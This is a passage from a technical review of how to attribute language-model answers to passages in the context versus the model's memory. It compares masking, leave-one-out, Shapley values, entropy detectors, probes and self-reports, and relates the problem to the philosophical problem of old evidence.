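Yuan and colleagues masked parts of documents to see how copies affect tests of dependence. They covered text with grey boxes, or replaced it with a placeholder for a text-only model, so the rest of each page stayed in place. Each input had six pages, including the marked page and a page with a copy. For questions that a model answered correctly with nothing masked, they masked either the marked passage alone or every copy they had found.

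| Model | Correct answers with a copy | Still correct, marked passage masked (%) | Still correct, every copy masked (%) | Correct after the first mask but not the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |

For 41–56% of these answers, testing only the marked passage would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Masking random text of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers. But the samples are small, and the interval for Qwen2.5-VL runs from 37% to 75%. The researchers also chose inputs that contained a copy, so the figures don't measure how often removing a single passage misleads in ordinary use. Such inputs aren't rare, though. For half of 48 questions with a copy on another page, the top five keyword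 search results included both a marked page and a copy.

Two of the four models failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. The check used control questions whose evidence seemed to have no copies and that the model couldn't answer without the document. If masking works, few correct answers to these questions should stay correct when the marked passage is hidden, and the limit was 20%. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and the text-only model (11.6%) passed, but InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 (28.4%) failed.

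The failures don't undermine the main result much. In 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving answers and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19, the fact was still somewhere in the input, such as in a picture. These hidden copies let an answer survive both masks, which lowers the figures in the last column. The two models that passed the check also had the two highest figures in that column.

GPT-6.1's other five surviving answers apparently came from memory. A no-evidence baseline would not have detected this, because the model couldn't answer these questions without a document. The unmasked pages may have helped it recall the source.

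Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model, with 128 random removals per question. The marked passage scored an average of 32.8 on 44 control questions but 10.1 on 24 questions with copies. All the copies together scored 30.6, so ContextCite had split roughly the same credit among them. The marked passage's average rank also fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so an auditor who read only the top few passages could easily miss it. The rankings of individual passages were not very stable, with a correlation of 0.46 between the results from 64 and 128 removals.

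### Finding the copies automatically

Masking every copy of a fact requires a list of the copies. Most benchmarks don't provide one, so Yuan and colleagues built a program to make it. A model writes the marked fact as a sentence and lists its key strings, such as "1931". The program searches the document for text that contains those strings or resembles the sentence, and the model checks whether each candidate states the same fact. The program then masks the original and every confirmed copy.

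With three of the models, this closed 78% of the gap between masking only the marked passage and masking every copy the researchers knew of. The share of answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38%, compared with 20–24% after masking every known copy. Adding the same amount of unrelated text to the mask changed the share by less than five percentage points, so the loss of context doesn't explain the fall.

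The program did less well at finding copies in whole documents. The researchers wanted it to find at least 70% of the pages with copies, but it found 47%, or 55% after a reviewer added pages missing from the original labels. In the masking test, only copies on the six pages mattered, and the program found one for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly.

A cruder method masks every block of text that contains a key string. This left only 8–21% of answers correct, but it covered three times the area. In the footbridge example, it would also hide a sentence about a council meeting in 1931. It changed whether the answer was correct on 9.5% of control questions, compared with 3.3% for the program that checks each candidate. The checked version is better for testing whether an answer depends on a particular fact, because the cruder one also removes other facts.

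### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared three edits to a retrieved passage: removing it, replacing it with one that doesn't support the answer, and adding a second copy. They used HotpotQA questions with five retrieved passages each. Where possible, they edited a passage that the model's output listed as used and that annotators had marked as relevant.

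| Edit | Correct answers, Qwen-3 8B, 200 questions (%) | Correct answers, GPT-5.2, 100 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 69 |
| Passage removed | 28.5 | 48 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0 | 49 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5 | 67 |

Replacing a passage did about as much damage as removing it, which suggests that the damage came from losing the content rather than from shortening the input. Duplicating a passage did not significantly change accuracy, though it slightly changed which passages the models reported using. Accuracy can miss some effects of duplication, because a second copy could raise the probability of an already correct answer without changing the score.

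Jain and Vedam also tested 51 questions for which the search had found at least two marked passages. They removed two of these passages, separately and then together, and scored the answer's word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. Removing the first passage lowered the average score by 0.205, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

Most of the difference between the joint loss and the single losses comes from averaging over questions, since some answers depended on the first passage and others on the second. The large joint loss therefore doesn't show that the passages strongly interact. For each question, Jain and Vedam compared removing both passages with removing whichever one did more harm, and the extra loss averaged only 0.046.

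In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. As with the two copies, either passage was enough, perhaps with some help from the model's memory. Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary and suggest that the answer needed both, but if it had, removing either one would have harmed it, as with the Mill Bridge passages. Leave-one-out would have given both passages a score of zero.

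### Should copies share the credit?

The Shapley value divides credit equally between exact copies. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that a passage should earn credit only for information that the rest of the context lacks. In their example, a traveller asks three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this, and the third says to turn right. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues would credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, because crediting both might suggest that two independent sources had agreed.

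The RISE score starts from the conditional mutual information, which is how much information a passage adds about the model's output once the rest of the context is known. The score is this quantity divided by its total for all passages.

But the formula doesn't credit the first person, who also adds nothing once we know what the second person said. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. Crediting only the first would need an extra rule, such as favouring whoever spoke earlier. Without one, RISE is wrong about the history and the plaque in the same way as leave-one-out.

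The experiments don't show that RISE improves on leave-one-out. In a test with GPT-2 on 30 examples, the two methods had identical results on both measures. In another test, the researchers added duplicated text and measured how much this fragmented the credit, with lower scores being better. RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a method based on removals and 0.29 for attention weights.

In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared Shapley values with leave-one-out as ways to decide which retrieved sentences to keep. They trained a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question, then applied both methods to its estimates. In an example they constructed, two sentences give the new dose of a painkiller and two name the medical officer who issued it. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, while their Shapley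 values were between 0.5 and 0.8. A system that deleted every sentence with a leave-one-out score near zero would lose both facts.

Shapley values and leave-one-out performed almost equally well on ordinary benchmarks. On HotpotQA, the AUROC for separating supporting sentences from irrelevant ones was 0.784 with Shapley values and 0.779 with leave-one-out, and leave-one-out took less than half the time. Sampling also adds noise to Shapley values. When Chen and colleagues hid five facts in a long text, Shapley values needed about 500 sampled orders to match leave-one-out. The advantage of Shapley values therefore seems to depend on how many copies the evidence contains. The scores from both methods also reflect the small network's estimates of usefulness, so they don't measure how much any model that answers the questions depends on the evidence.

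Patel and colleagues share credit for another reason, to pay the publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses. Their method, MaxShapley, splits an answer into key points and has a language model score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources for a point is the best score in the set. If the history and the plaque both score 0.9 for the year, each receives 0.45. The method takes little compute because it never reruns the search engine's model with sources missing. For the same reason, it measures how well a source supports the answer, not how much the answer depends on that source. The history's publisher would receive the same payment if the model had answered from memory.

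Equal sharing also gives publishers a reason to duplicate their pages. If the history's publisher posted it twice and the search returned both versions, three sources would share the 0.9, and the publisher would receive 0.6 instead of 0.45.

Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards corroboration. A point is worth 1 with one supporting source and gains a fixed amount, such as 0.5, for each additional source. A point with two sources would then be worth 1.5, and each source would receive 0.75. They warn that this makes sense only when the sources are independent, rather than copies, syndicated articles or light rewrites.

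The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone shortening the input needs to know what a passage adds to the others, but should recalculate the scores after each deletion to avoid deleting every copy. Someone paying publishers has to divide the credit among the copies. A researcher measuring dependence on a fact can treat all of its copies as a single unit, so that the history and the plaque together score 0.90 and the credit doesn't have to be divided between them.

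### Do models treat repeated evidence as independent evidence?

A second source should raise confidence much more if it is independent of the first. In the earlier example of independent reports, the second one raised the probability of 1931 from 0.50 to 0.98. But if someone copied the plaque's text from the history, the plaque would show 1931 whether or not the history was right, so the probability should stay at 0.50.

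Naphade used 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, to test how models respond to repetition. The models first answered with no documents, then received documents that argued for the opposite answer. These documents were either distinct web pages or paraphrases of a single page.

| Model | Answers reversed, distinct documents (%) | Answers reversed, paraphrases (%) | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
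|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases reversed more answers than distinct documents did in all four models, and Naphade concludes that repeating an argument can persuade a model more than independent support does. Some of the difference might come from the number of documents, since the questions averaged fewer than five web pages per side, while a program can paraphrase one page any number of times. The paraphrases may therefore have had more chances to reverse an answer.

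The last two columns give the average number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only answers that did change. The average was lower for distinct documents than for paraphrases, but this doesn't prove that each distinct document had more influence. Paraphrases changed some answers that distinct documents didn't, and those may have been the hardest to change, which would raise the paraphrase average.

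The averages for paraphrases are all well above 1, and the models sometimes changed their answers only after several versions. A reader who recognised the repetition would change their mind after the first version or not at all, so the repetition itself probably influenced the models. A later paraphrase might also have changed an answer by putting the argument more clearly.

*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect in older models when the evidence contradicted their memory. The models accepted evidence restated in different words more often than other evidence with the same number of sentences. On one set of questions, three sentences of evidence that included paraphrases more than halved the rate at which models kept their remembered answer. Adding new details to the evidence helped less than restating it.

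## What can be measured when the model already knew the answer?

A passage can repeat what a model learned in training, just as it can repeat another passage. Adding the passage then barely changes the answer's probability, even if the model follows passages closely. Suppose a model gives "1931" a probability of 0.98 without the passage and 0.99 with it. The scores for this change under the confirmation measures are as follows.

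| Measure | Score | Highest possible score when the probability starts at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| r | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| l | 0.70 | No limit |
| Z | 0.50 | 1 |

Researchers call this a ceiling effect. The scores d and r must be tiny because the baseline is already near the top of the scale. l and Z can be larger, but they magnify a difference that is hard to measure. Estimating the two probabilities by repeating the question would take about 2,300 runs with the passage and 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

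Now suppose the experimenter changes the year in the passage to 1958, and the same model answers 1958 in 85% of runs. The passage contributed almost nothing to the probability of "1931", yet it largely controls which year the model gives. Both results can hold because the first compares the passage with no passage, while the second compares it with one that gives a different year. Similarly, someone who knows a friend's phone number by heart might still read it from a list while dialling, and would then dial a wrong number if the list had a misprint, even though they could have dialled correctly without it.

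Control is also much easier to measure here than contribution. If the model gives the edited year in 85 of 100 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 77–91%. The edit doesn't show where the original answer came from, since the model may rely on memory until a passage contradicts it.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem. In 1980, Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often support new theories with facts they already knew, which Bayesian confirmation theory seems to rule out. For example, the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun gradually shifts, and Newton's physics could not explain all of the shift. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity predicted the unexplained part, about 43 seconds of arc per century. Physicists count this as strong evidence for the theory, although astronomers had known about the shift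 long before.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, derives the difficulty from Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

Anyone who is already certain of e gives it a probability of 1, with or without h. The formula then reduces to P(h | e) = P(h), so e doesn't confirm h, and d, r, l and Z are all zero. If e instead had a probability of 0.99, it could multiply the probability of h by at most 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%, because P(e | h) can't exceed 1.

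Einstein's case only partly matches the footbridge example, because his contemporaries were sure of the evidence but not of the theory, whereas the model is nearly sure of the answer itself. A closer match is what Eells (1990) calls the problem of old new evidence in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*. Someone has a theory, learns a fact that supports it and becomes more confident. Later, the same fact can't raise their confidence again, though it is still good evidence. Similarly, training has already raised the model's probability for 1931.

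### Can one set aside what one already knows?

An obvious approach is to ask how much the evidence would have raised the probability of a hypothesis for someone who didn't yet know the evidence. Colin Howson developed this idea in the 1980s. It works well for coin tosses, because each hypothesis about the coin's bias gives the results a definite probability, which one can calculate as if the tosses hadn't happened.

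Other cases are less clear. Sprenger notes that removing a fact from someone's beliefs may leave other beliefs that imply it. Going back to before the person learned the fact may not help either, because belief can grow gradually. Eells adds that without the evidence, some theories would never have occurred to anyone. In an extreme case, knowing the fact may once have saved the person's life, so without it they would have no beliefs at all.

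Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the counterfactual reply for anyone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. On that view, a person's probabilities must reflect what they believe now, so giving a known fact a probability below 1 is incoherent.

Eells prefers to count evidence in favour of a theory if learning it actually raised the person's confidence in the theory at some time in the past. Whether it counts can then depend on the order in which the person learned things. In Eells's example, a theory starts with a probability of 0.5. Evidence E alone would raise it to 0.7, evidence F alone would raise it to 0.9, and the two together would give 0.8. E therefore raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 if the person learns it first, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 if they learn F first.

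Eells credits Brian Skyrms with a way to remove the effect of order by comparing the probability given all the evidence with the probability given everything except E. By this test, E counts against the theory in both histories, because the probability is 0.8 with E and 0.9 without it. The calculation has the same form as leave-one-out, so it would also give no credit to either of two facts that carry the same information.

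Daniel Garber argued in 1983 that scientists in these cases learn something new, namely that the theory implies the old evidence. To allow for this, he relaxed the standard Bayesian assumption that a rational person already knows every logical truth. Richard Jeffrey then proposed conditions under which this discovery would make the theory more probable. But as Sprenger explains, these conditions can be too demanding. If the theory seemed equally likely to imply the evidence and to imply its opposite, they require the discovery to at least double the theory's probability, which is impossible if that probability is already above 0.5.

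The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a more basic objection, that Garber's reply addresses a different question. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity, not that a fact about logic did. Howson accepts that discovering the logical fact probably made Einstein more confident in the theory, but denies that this makes the discovery evidence, since a drug might also make someone more confident.

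Sprenger's own solution combines Garber's approach with counterfactual probabilities. Pregel (2023) objects that the puzzle is how the discovery made scientists who already knew the evidence more confident, so an account that removes this knowledge doesn't solve it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that Sprenger's solution and a similar one by Hartmann and Fitelson are either unsound or under-motivated.

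Howson's later solution uses only what each theory implies. General relativity makes the observed shift practically certain, and Newton's physics makes it extremely improbable, whatever anyone already knows. The ratio of these probabilities strongly favours general relativity, but the ratio isn't enough by itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and counts the heads. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives that number a small probability. A rival hypothesis, that the coin would land heads exactly that many times and that the moon is mostly green cheese, gives it a probability of 1. To avoid favouring the rival, we also have to judge how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, and Bayesians have long disagreed about how to do this objectively. Howson thinks a rough judgment is enough when the ratio is very large.

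Christensen's measure s is another possible solution because it compares the theory's probability if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false. Suppose a theory implies e, so the theory must be false if e is false. Suppose also that e has a probability of 0.99 and that the theory has a probability of 0.60 if e is true. The theory's current probability is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, so d is only 0.006, but s is 0.60. Sprenger points out that this fails when e is certain, because the usual formula for the theory's probability given that e is false would then divide by zero.

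### Invented facts, recent facts and edited facts

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, and the comparisons that follow are our own. There may be no definite answer to what a person would have believed without a piece of evidence, but an experimenter can try to build a model that lacks the evidence by training it again without any document that mentions the footbridge's opening. Retraining would be extremely expensive, and the entanglement that troubles philosophers would still be a problem, because the model might work out the year from related facts, such as the date of the flood.

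An easier approach is to ask about a different fact that the model can't have learned, such as the opening year of an invented footbridge. The no-evidence probability should be close to zero, so the likelihood gap can be large. If the model reports the year in the passage, it almost certainly got the year from there.

The same test works with real documents if they report facts from after the training data ends, but it needs more care. A newspaper may have announced an opening date in advance, or the training data may run later than the experimenter thinks. For questions such as who holds a public office, the model may have learned an earlier answer that conflicts with the new passage. Running the model without the passage should reveal most of these cases.

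Both tests avoid the ceiling by measuring how a model uses a passage when it has no competing memory of the answer. It may use passages differently when it does have one. For example, a model that reports invented years perfectly could still answer with a memorized year when the passage corrects it.

Editing a known fact deals with that case directly, and it resembles Christensen's reply. The experimenter compares the passage with one that contradicts it, rather than with no passage. If the edited passage lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.99 to 0.10, the difference is 0.89, although d was only 0.01. The experimenter can put a different year in the input however sure the model is of the original one, so this method avoids division by zero. The result isn't exactly s, because a passage that gives 1958 supplies a specific alternative as well as implying that the first passage was wrong.

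### How prior knowledge affects detection

To test how much prior knowledge matters, Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B their questions without any passages. They then divided the claims from their substitution test by whether the model could already produce the original number.

| | Model could already produce the number | Model could not |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 220 | 205 |
| Kept the original number after the edit | 29 (13.2%) | 6 (2.9%) |
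| Followed the edited passages | 191 | 199 |
| Detector's AUROC | 0.651 | 0.812 |

Claims the model already knew were more than four times as likely to come from memory. Even so, the model followed the edited passages for 87% of them, so passages often strongly control an answer even when the model already knew it. For the six answers in the other column, the passages may have helped the model recall a number that it couldn't produce from the question alone.

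The detector measures how much the entropy changes when the passages are removed, and a small change suggests that the model answered from memory. Its AUROC was 0.776 across all claims, but much of this comes from separating numbers the model already knew from numbers it didn't. A crude detector that flagged every known number would catch 29 of the 35 answers from memory, but 191 of its 220 flags would be false. We calculate that its AUROC would be about 0.67, which is more than halfway from guessing (0.5) to the real detector's score.

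The separate parts of the entropy score support the same conclusion. The table shows the AUROC for the entropy in each run and for the change in entropy between runs.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.501 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.736 | 0.478 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.697 |

For these models, using only the run without passages works almost as well as comparing the two runs. Using only the run with passages works no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues explain that once the input includes a supporting passage, the model is confident of the number whether it remembered it or read it. The useful information is therefore how confident the model was before it was given the passage.

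They conclude that the detector measures what the model knew, not what it used. When a passage agrees with the model's memory, both give "1931", so showing that the model remembers the year doesn't show which one it used. They add that knowledge and use coincide only when the passage contradicts the model's memory. But the two seem to differ even then, because the model followed the edited passages, which contradicted its memory, for 191 of the 220 numbers it knew.

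The fall in AUROC from 0.812 to 0.651 is weaker support for their conclusion than it looks. The higher figure is based on only six answers from memory. By a standard approximation, the two figures have standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference between 13.2% and 2.9% is much more reliable. The researchers tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, so a method that reads its internal values might still separate knowledge from use.

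### The four-condition protocol

Some researchers adjust for prior knowledge by dividing the improvement that evidence brings by the improvement that was possible. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, asks a model the same questions under four conditions:

- **No evidence.** The model sees only the question.
- **Full context.** It sees a long text that contains the evidence and many irrelevant passages.
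- **Retrieved evidence.** It sees the parts of that text that a search program selected.
- **Isolated evidence.** It sees only the passages marked as necessary for the answer.

If S is the average score in a condition, the share of the possible advantage that the model recovered from the full context is:

recovered advantage = (S_full − S_none) / (S_isolated − S_none)

The same formula works for retrieved evidence. If a model scores 0.20 with no evidence, 0.80 with isolated evidence and 0.65 with the full context, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.60 gain from isolated evidence, or 75%. The formula closely resembles Z. If isolated evidence always led to a perfect score, the denominator would be 1 − S_none, as in Z when a probability rises.

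Xia used two datasets of 200 questions each and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. One dataset consisted of artificially generated questions, which serve as a test on invented facts. The other came from HotpotQA.

| Questions | Model | Score with no evidence | Recovered from full context | Recovered from retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.000 | 0.583 | 0.981 |
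| Generated | Qwen3-14B | 0.008 | 0.535 | 0.994 |
| Generated | Gemma3-12B | 0.000 | 0.515 | 0.842 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.906 | 0.639 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.787 | 0.557 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.719 | 0.536 |

The first column of scores shows why the baseline matters. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.733 with the full context but still scored 0.241 with no evidence. On the generated questions, the models had to get almost all their correct answers from the text.

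The models did better with retrieved evidence on the generated questions, but better with the full context on HotpotQA. Xia suggests that the HotpotQA search often missed one of the passages needed for an answer. The weak full-context results on generated questions are harder to interpret. In a larger test, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.999 of the advantage from texts of about 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At the longest length, the models recovered most when the evidence was near the end. The results would look much the same if the software passed only about the last 5,000 tokens to the model. Xia set a limit of 32,768 tokens, but it would be worth checking that the models received the whole text.

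### When the denominator is small

The recovered advantage ratio becomes unstable when a model already knows most of the answers. Suppose it answers 45 of 50 questions correctly with no evidence and 46 with isolated evidence. If it gets 47 right with the full context, the ratio is 2, and if it gets 44 right, the ratio is −1. Each additional correct answer with the full context raises the ratio by 1. If the model had started with 5 correct answers and reached 45 with isolated evidence, each would raise it by only 0.025.

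The ratio has no useful meaning when isolated evidence doesn't improve the score. Xia calculated it for each group of similar questions and excluded any group in which the model scored no higher with isolated evidence than with no evidence. For each model, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups, and all the removed groups contained questions that compare two things. Without evidence, the models averaged 0.70 to 0.78 in the excluded groups, compared with 0.21 to 0.24 in the remaining groups.

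The exclusions remove many of the questions for which prior knowledge matters most. For those questions, an experimenter would have to edit the evidence to find out whether the model follows it. Chance also affects which groups remain, because many are very small. The nine groups excluded for Qwen2.5-14B contained 13 questions in total. With 500 questions instead of 200, only 3 to 8 of 46 groups were excluded.

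The ratio can also exceed 1 for reasons other than chance. On the generated questions, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.981 with retrieved evidence but 0.909 with isolated evidence, which gives a ratio of 1.079. The text around the marked passages may have helped. Xia's main results report ratios above 1 as 1 and negative ratios as 0. This makes averages easier to read but can distort them. If one group has a ratio of −1 and another has 1, their average is 0, but it becomes 0.5 after this change.

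Giving groups with larger denominators more weight reduces the influence of the unstable ones. For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, this raised the recovered advantage from 0.906 to 0.948 with the full context and from 0.639 to 0.656 with retrieved evidence. The full context remained better for all three models. It was also better when Xia compared the raw scores for all 200 questions, which requires no denominator.

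### The Hallucination Dependence Index

Gonehal, Wen and Novey (2026), in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, divide by the amount of unsupported content that a model produces without evidence. Their index is the fraction of this content that disappears when the model receives the evidence. If u₀ is the rate of unsupported content without evidence and u₁ is the rate with it, this definition amounts to:

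index = (u₀ − u₁) / u₀

For example, if the rate falls from 80% to 8%, the index is 0.9. The researchers tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases, changing only the evidence in the prompt. Another model judged the outputs, and the researchers used two experts' agreed judgments as a reference.

With the evidence, the share of supported claims ranged only from 81.9% to 93.2%, but the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. Gonehal and colleagues point out that the share of supported claims can't distinguish a model that reads the evidence from one that learned in training what such patients are usually like.

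The index's denominator can also become too small. A model that declines to answer without evidence produces little unsupported content for the evidence to remove. If its rate fell from 2% to 1%, its index would be only 0.5, although it invented far less than the model whose rate fell from 80% to 8%. A low index can also mean that a model repeats content from memory with or without the evidence.

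To separate these explanations, the researchers measured how similar in meaning a model's outputs were with and without the evidence. GPT-5.4-mini had a low index, but the overlap in meaning was only 3.2%, so they attribute the low index to appropriate refusals.

They also argue that looking only at answers given with evidence can reverse the models' safety ranking. With evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher rate of supported claims than a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash (93.2% compared with 81.9%). Without evidence, Gemini 3 made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases, compared with 64.8% for Gemini 2.5. But Gemini 3 did worse in both conditions, so these figures are a poor reason to call it safer. The index measures how much difference the evidence makes, so a model can raise its score by inventing more when it has no evidence.

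## Which measures agree with independent tests?

Researchers check whether a score works by comparing it with labels obtained independently. Provenance labels record whether an answer came from the evidence or from parametric knowledge, and experimenters usually create them by editing the evidence. Support labels record whether the evidence gives good reason to accept the answer, and people usually assign them after reading the evidence and the answer.

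A measure that does well on labels of support may not do well on labels of provenance, and vice versa. If a model recalls 1931 from training without using a passage that gives the same year, a perfect test of support would pass the answer, but a perfect test of provenance would flag it.

### Ten scores compared on provenance

Abbas and colleagues labelled answers by changing a number in the passages, then computed ten scores for those answers. The table gives each score's average, lowest and highest AUROC across their six models.

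| Score | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed number, with and without evidence | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Change in entropy at the disputed number | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| ConSens | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| SelfCite sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Likelihood gap over the whole sentence | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Leave-one-out, sum over passages | 0.62 | 0.55–0.68 |
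| Leave-one-out, largest single passage | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| SelfCite necessity | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Entailment checker | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| TrustMargin | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The top two scores compare the model's predictions with and without the evidence at the exact position of the disputed number. The entropy score beat the entailment checker by a significant margin on all six models, leave-one-out on four, and the whole-sentence likelihood gap on only three. The averages include the smallest model, which produced only six answers from memory. Without it, the top two scores average 0.77.

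Both scores also had the advantage that the number to examine was already identified. Without that advantage, the entropy score reached only 0.668 on Qwen2.5-7B, not far above the 0.619 for ConSens.

Methods that remove passages did worse. ContextCite, which the researchers ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507 (95% interval 0.413–0.605), despite using 64 random removals for each claim. Abbas and colleagues note that removing a passage has little effect when the model can get the same number from another passage or from memory.

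Scores that use only the run with the evidence were near chance on every model except the smallest, which had too few cases to interpret.

Abbas and colleagues' explanation for why entailment checkers fail is a good one for ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their experiment. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, but the edited passages in their experiment no longer agreed with the model's memory. When they checked only the cited passage, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, while 96.5% of the cited answers from the evidence did.

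This checker gave the answers from memory a higher average entailment score (0.329 compared with 0.214), when a reliable one should have scored them lower. Three other checkers also did little better than guessing, so the result partly reflects how poorly these checkers detect whether a passage supports an answer. A better checker might do well on the edited passages, but it still couldn't show whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory when the two agree.

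### Fixing what the model remembers

Researchers can also create provenance labels by controlling what the model has learned. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, further trained three models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withheld another. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions and supplied three passages from each collection with every question.

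The researchers adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to predict which passages came from the training collection. If removing a relevant passage made little difference to the answer, they assumed that the model had already learned its contents in training. The predictions were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, and the best result was 52%. One of the models was Qwen3-32B, so the failure isn't confined to very small models.

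These labels record whether the model had trained on a passage, but a model can still use a passage it has seen before. A passage could also have a low score because the question didn't require it. The researchers chose passages for relevance and did not check that each one was necessary.

Trinh and colleagues also explain why standard tests of attribution methods can miss this problem. One common test removes the highest-scoring passages and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Another checks how well the scores predict the effects of various removals. Both tests favour methods that calculate their scores from removals. ContextCite, one such method, reached 0.97 out of 1 on the second test with one set of questions.

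### Looking inside the model, or asking it

A model's internal values may contain information that its output probabilities don't reflect. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built examples in which the model had only one source for a name, by deleting the name from the passage if the model could already recall it and leaving it in otherwise.

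The best classifier scored 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for perfect classification. A simpler version that used the first token of the answer scored about 0.92. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65–0.68, so the internal values helped a lot. The near-chance results for scores taken with the evidence present therefore apply to output probabilities, not to everything a researcher could measure in that run.

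The classifier may still be detecting something simpler than provenance, such as whether the answer appears in the passage. The researchers tested this by giving models questions they could answer from memory, along with passages that mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. The simpler classifier's score fell to 0.724. When the passage and the model's memory both contained the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Those cases have no independent labels, so nobody knows how many of the attributions are right.

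A user might prefer to ask the model what it relied on. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. When the document said that the capital of France was Tokyo, the models usually answered "Tokyo" and reported using the document. When the document was irrelevant, they usually answered "Paris" and reported using their own knowledge.

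To see how the models produced these reports, the researchers changed the values a model stores for each token as it reads. They did this after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Replacing the stored values for the document never changed the report. Replacing the values for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document changed the report every time, to match that other run. The report therefore depends on information stored during answering, not on the model rereading the document.

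That makes the reports more than guesses, but the trace might record only that a relevant document was available. When the document gave Paris as the capital, the models answered "Paris" and reported using the document, but they may not have used it. The researchers also analysed only runs that began with the expected answer and report. They don't claim that such reports are reliable in general.

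### Tests against judgments of support

For support, the most direct comparison is in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026). Bouke averaged the likelihood gap over the tokens of each sentence in an answer and treated a small gap as a sign that the evidence didn't support the sentence. The models that scored the answers had not written them, so the results concern whether the evidence supported the answers, not whether the original model used it.

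The labels came from three benchmarks:

- **RAGTruth.** Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had two people mark unsupported text in each answer. The two agreed on 91.8% of answers about whether there was any, and on 78.8% of the marked passages of text. A true detail still counted as unsupported if the evidence didn't mention it.
- **TofuEval.** Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, employed professional linguistic annotators to check each sentence in summaries of conversations. Bouke used the summaries of city council meetings.
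- **RAGBench.** Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, used GPT-4 to write the labels. On one subset, with questions about a car manual, it agreed with people on 93% of answers. The other subsets lack this check, so results on this benchmark partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

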